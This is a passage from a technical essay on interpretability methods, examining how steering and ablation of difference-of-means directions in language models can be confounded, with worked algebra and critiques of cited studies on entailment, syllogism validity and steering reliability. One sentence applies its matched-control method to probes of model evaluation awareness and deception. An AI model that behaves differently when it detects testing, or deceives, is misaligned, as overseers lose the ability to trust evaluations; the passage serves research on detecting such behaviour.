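Yuan and Vlachos suggest three ways to build a better vector, but report no results for them. The first is to balance the classes within the successes and within the failures. This sets $s = f = 1/2$, which makes both weights in the table zero. But it requires data for all four combinations of class and outcome, and when Llama was given no worked examples, it got no contradictions right and only about 31 entailments wrong.

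The second is to delete the part of the vector that lies along $w_C - w_E$, as the earlier oracle deleted the topic direction. Yuan and Vlachos did not measure how much of the vector lies along that line. If nearly all of it does, the deletion leaves mostly noise, which rescaling to length 1 would magnify. Some label preference could also survive, because the last three layers may turn other directions into a preference for one answer.

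The third is to swap the labels in the templates, so that no answer word always goes with the same relation. This would remove a bias towards a particular word, but not a bias towards judging that one sentence follows from the other, whatever the word for it. The model seems to have the second kind of bias, because it still recognised no contradictions when Yuan and Vlachos renamed the labels "Yes" and "No", or "A" and "B".

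### When the model itself mixes two concepts

Using better examples to remove a confound from the construction data can't separate two concepts that the model itself encodes along overlapping directions. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied a possible case with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises. A conclusion counts as plausible here if it is true in the real world. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but has an implausible conclusion.

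Bertolazzi and colleagues found that all ten models they tested were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was plausible. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised all of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but 61% of those with implausible ones. It correctly judged 67.5% of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and 98% of those with implausible ones. They call the average of these two gaps the content effect. It was 0.348 when the model answered directly and 0.096 when it reasoned step by step.

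The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for validity from the syllogisms and another for plausibility from a separate set of true and false statements. In the two main models, the cosine between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The cosine between validity and two control concepts was only 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

The syllogisms are balanced, since each logical form occurs equally often with plausible and implausible conclusions. But Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the activations by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, to capture what the model believes. This makes plausibility a confound again. Judging by Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies, about 70% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid, so $p - q$ is about 0.35.

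The results with step-by-step reasoning are therefore better evidence of an overlap in the model. With this prompting, Qwen3-14B's content effect was only 0.014, so its answers hardly depended on plausibility, but the two directions were still similar. Across all models, the type of prompt did not significantly affect the similarity.

Another possible explanation is that the two directions share a component for approval, much as the entailment vector contained a preference for a label. "Valid" and "true" are both approving answers, and the activations come from the position just before the answer. The controls test whether a request is harmful and whether one term is broader than another. They don't rule out this explanation, because neither has such a clear approving answer. A better control would test whether a word is spelled correctly or a sentence is grammatical.

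If the overlap is real, balanced data can't remove it, as a small example shows. Let validity contribute $a = (1, 0)$, invalidity $-a$, a plausible conclusion $b = (3, 4)$, and an implausible one nothing. The cosine between $a$ and $b$ is 0.6. With balanced data, the difference of means is (2, 0), exactly along $a$. But a valid argument with an implausible conclusion lies at (1, 0) and scores 2, while an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion lies at (−1, 0) + (3, 4) = (2, 4) and scores 4. Deleting the part of the direction along $b$ gives (1.28, −0.96), which changes the scores to 1.28 and −1.28, so the valid argument now scores higher. This corrects the probe but leaves the model unchanged, and its later layers may still use the first coordinate.

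Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the text used to train the models, where valid arguments usually have true premises. Nobody has tested this, but if they are right, the same kind of correlation can enter a direction through both the model's training data and the construction data.

Model-prompt combinations with more similar directions also had larger content effects. The content effect was about 0.056 larger for each 0.1 increase in the cosine. This relationship may be partly circular, because a larger content effect means the model's answers depend more on plausibility, and those answers determine the validity direction.

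### Adding and deleting

Steering adds a direction to the activation $h$, and ablation deletes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - \hat v\,(\hat v \cdot h)$$

Steering tests whether pushing along the direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs the information along that direction at that point in the network.

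Suppose, for simplicity, that the behaviour depends on the activation through a single readout $r$, so its strength is $r \cdot h$. The two interventions change it by

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} = \alpha\,(r \cdot \hat v), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ablate}} = -(r \cdot \hat v)(\hat v \cdot h)$$

Both changes depend on $r \cdot \hat v$, the overlap between the direction and the readout, and not on what the researcher meant the direction to represent. If the model uses a confound to choose its answers, a direction that consists entirely of the confound passes both tests.

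Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted the plausibility direction while Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B judged validity. At some late layers, this flipped a large share of the models' answers. A researcher who had built the direction from true and false statements and labelled it "validity" would have concluded from these flips that it represented validity.

A direction that mixes the concept with a confound can pass the steering test and fail the ablation test. Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, which encodes the concept, and the direction is (1, 5), which mostly encodes the confound. Adding a large enough multiple of this direction changes the first coordinate and hence the behaviour. But ablating it from a positive example at (1, 0) leaves (0.96, −0.19), so the first coordinate keeps 96% of its value.

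Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. If the model stores the same information in two coordinates and adds them, deleting one still leaves the other to determine the answer. This redundancy might explain why Xing and colleagues' models still recognised most emotions after the span of the emotion vectors was deleted. Later layers may also rebuild what an earlier deletion removed.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) deleted directions for 17 concepts, such as negation and urgency, in 29 models. On average, this reduced the separation between positive and negative examples at the final layer by 66.3%. In three models, Henry also deleted the direction at several depths at once. This removed more of the separation than the best single-depth deletion in one model, but less in the other two. An early deletion changes later activations, so directions computed beforehand may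 no longer fit them.

### Directions that pass one test and fail another

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) compares classification, steering and deletion for one concept, the pleasantness of a described situation, in Llama-2-7b-chat. Logistic regression classified best, with about 83% accuracy, but its direction steered worse than most others in later layers. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78% accuracy without any training data.

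Deletion gave a different ranking. After deleting each direction, the researchers trained a new classifier on separate examples. Deleting the logistic or "Love"–"Hate" direction had no visible effect on this classifier, while deleting the difference of means removed much of the information. But the difference of means has an advantage unrelated to meaning, because deleting it removes all linear information about the label from the data used to compute it, as LEACE does, even if the classes differ only by a confound. The test also measures what a new classifier can detect, not whether the model's behaviour changes.

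Ying and colleagues similarly found that general truth directions classified statements in every domain but steered answers less well than domain-specific ones.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, using seven types of prompt for each. The prompts differed in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosines, because vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples with the same type of prompt had cosines above 0.99. Vectors from all seven types moved the model towards the intended answer on average, and no type was clearly best.

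The readout formula shows how this can happen. Two vectors of length 1 can each have a component of 0.26 along $r$ and be otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is then only 0.07, but they have the same effect on the behaviour. The rest of each vector could come from the prompt format, and a test of average steering strength would not detect it.

However, vectors with similar average effects can affect individual prompts differently. About a third of the test prompts moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on these experiments, reports that the effects of different prompt types were often correlated above 0.8 across behaviours. Across individual test prompts, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. The vectors are therefore not interchangeable,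 and comparing them prompt by prompt could reveal further differences.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't determine a unique steering vector even in principle. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

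$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ also works, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it requires such a $v_0$ to exist. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate. It usually has many more rows than columns, so its shape does not guarantee that a $v_0$ exists. The matrix also changes with the prompt, so an equivalent vector would have to satisfy the condition on every prompt. Directions with almost no effect are much easier to find, and in practice they cause the same problem.

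Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. This supports the argument less strongly than it seems to, because a random vector overlaps very little with any particular readout.

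They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors with almost no effect would also differ little, so the comparison is informative only for traits that each vector clearly changes on its own.

### One vector for four tasks

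Hewitt (2026), who devised the random-label test with Liang, goes further in questioning what steering shows. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt trained a single vector that, at each of four strengths, steered a model towards a different task and no other. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

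These results contradict the common assumptions that a larger amount of a concept direction means more of the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. If one direction can produce four behaviours, success at a single strength can't establish what the direction stands for.

One objection is that Hewitt found the vectors by optimisation, which can exploit combinations of activations that ordinary text never produces. A difference of means is calculated without a search. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, that optimised vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it.

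The objection limits the result, because a search over thousands of numbers can satisfy four conditions at once, whereas an average of activations is unlikely to do so by accident. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But anyone who interprets a steering result still has to justify the interpretation, and part of that is easy to check. If a direction represents one concept, increasing its strength should produce more of the same behaviour over a reasonable range. Researchers can test this by steering at several strengths and looking for unintended changes.

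### Why random directions are a weak control

Researchers often compare a concept direction with random directions of the same length. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, and for a random vector they are all equally large on average. Its squared cosine with any fixed direction $r$ is therefore on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat u \cdot \hat r)^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}$$

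In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.016 with the readout (a mean squared cosine of about 0.00024). A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 would steer about six times as strongly.

Henry's results show how easy this control is to beat. Deleting a random direction reduced the separation between classes by only 0.07%, compared with 66.3% for the concept direction. In all 472 combinations of model and concept, deleting the concept direction reduced the separation more than deleting any of ten random ones, though Henry had excluded 21 other combinations in which deleting the concept direction did not reduce the separation. The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but Henry warns against treating it as an effect size because it roughly doubles when the number of dimensions doubles. The comparison shows that deleting an arbitrary direction isn't enough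 to produce the effect, but it can't show that the separation comes from the concept, since deleting a direction for a confound that separates the classes would also have a larger effect than deleting random ones.

In the entailment study, random vectors of the same length as the steering vector left the answers unchanged, although the steering vector was mainly a label bias.

Yuan and Vlachos also built a vector after shuffling which examples counted as successes, and it made the model answer "contradiction" to every contradiction. They attribute this to the link between label and outcome, but shuffling removes that link on average. A more likely explanation is that each shuffle leaves a small chance difference between the two groups, mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. If one of those directions encodes the answer label, scaling the difference to length 1 produces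 a strong label vector. Its sign would be random, so about half of all shuffles should push the model towards "entailment" instead. Shuffled outcomes are therefore a harder control than random directions, but researchers need to run many shuffles.

A matched confound direction is a more informative control. To build one, researchers vary the suspected confound while keeping the concept fixed, then use the resulting direction at the same layer and token positions as the concept direction. For example, let $c$ and $k$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the concept and the confound, and let the direction under test be $v = 0.6c + 0.8k$. The table shows the effect of adding each direction, scaled to length 1, in a 4,096-dimensional space.

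| Direction added | Behaviour depends on the concept | Behaviour depends on the confound |
|---|---|---|
| Direction under test, $v$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Random direction, typical size | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Confound direction, $k$ | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $v$ with $k$ deleted, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows distinguish the two cases, whereas the comparison with a random direction does not, because the direction under test easily beats the random one in both columns. For evaluation awareness, the matched direction could contrast benchmark format with free-form text, with the prompt's purpose held fixed. For deception, it could contrast an instruction to lie with an instruction to be honest, using only answers in which the model told the truth anyway.

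The same comparison works for ablation if the two deletions change the activations by similar amounts. Khan and colleagues found that the size of the change can matter a great deal. As in the earlier example of deleting a topic direction, the estimated confound direction must also contain little of the concept. If the model itself encodes the concept and the confound in overlapping directions, as it may with validity and plausibility, even a perfect estimate of the confound direction contains part of the concept. The last row of the table would then understate the concept's effect, and the row for $k$ would show an effect even when the behaviour depends only on the concept.
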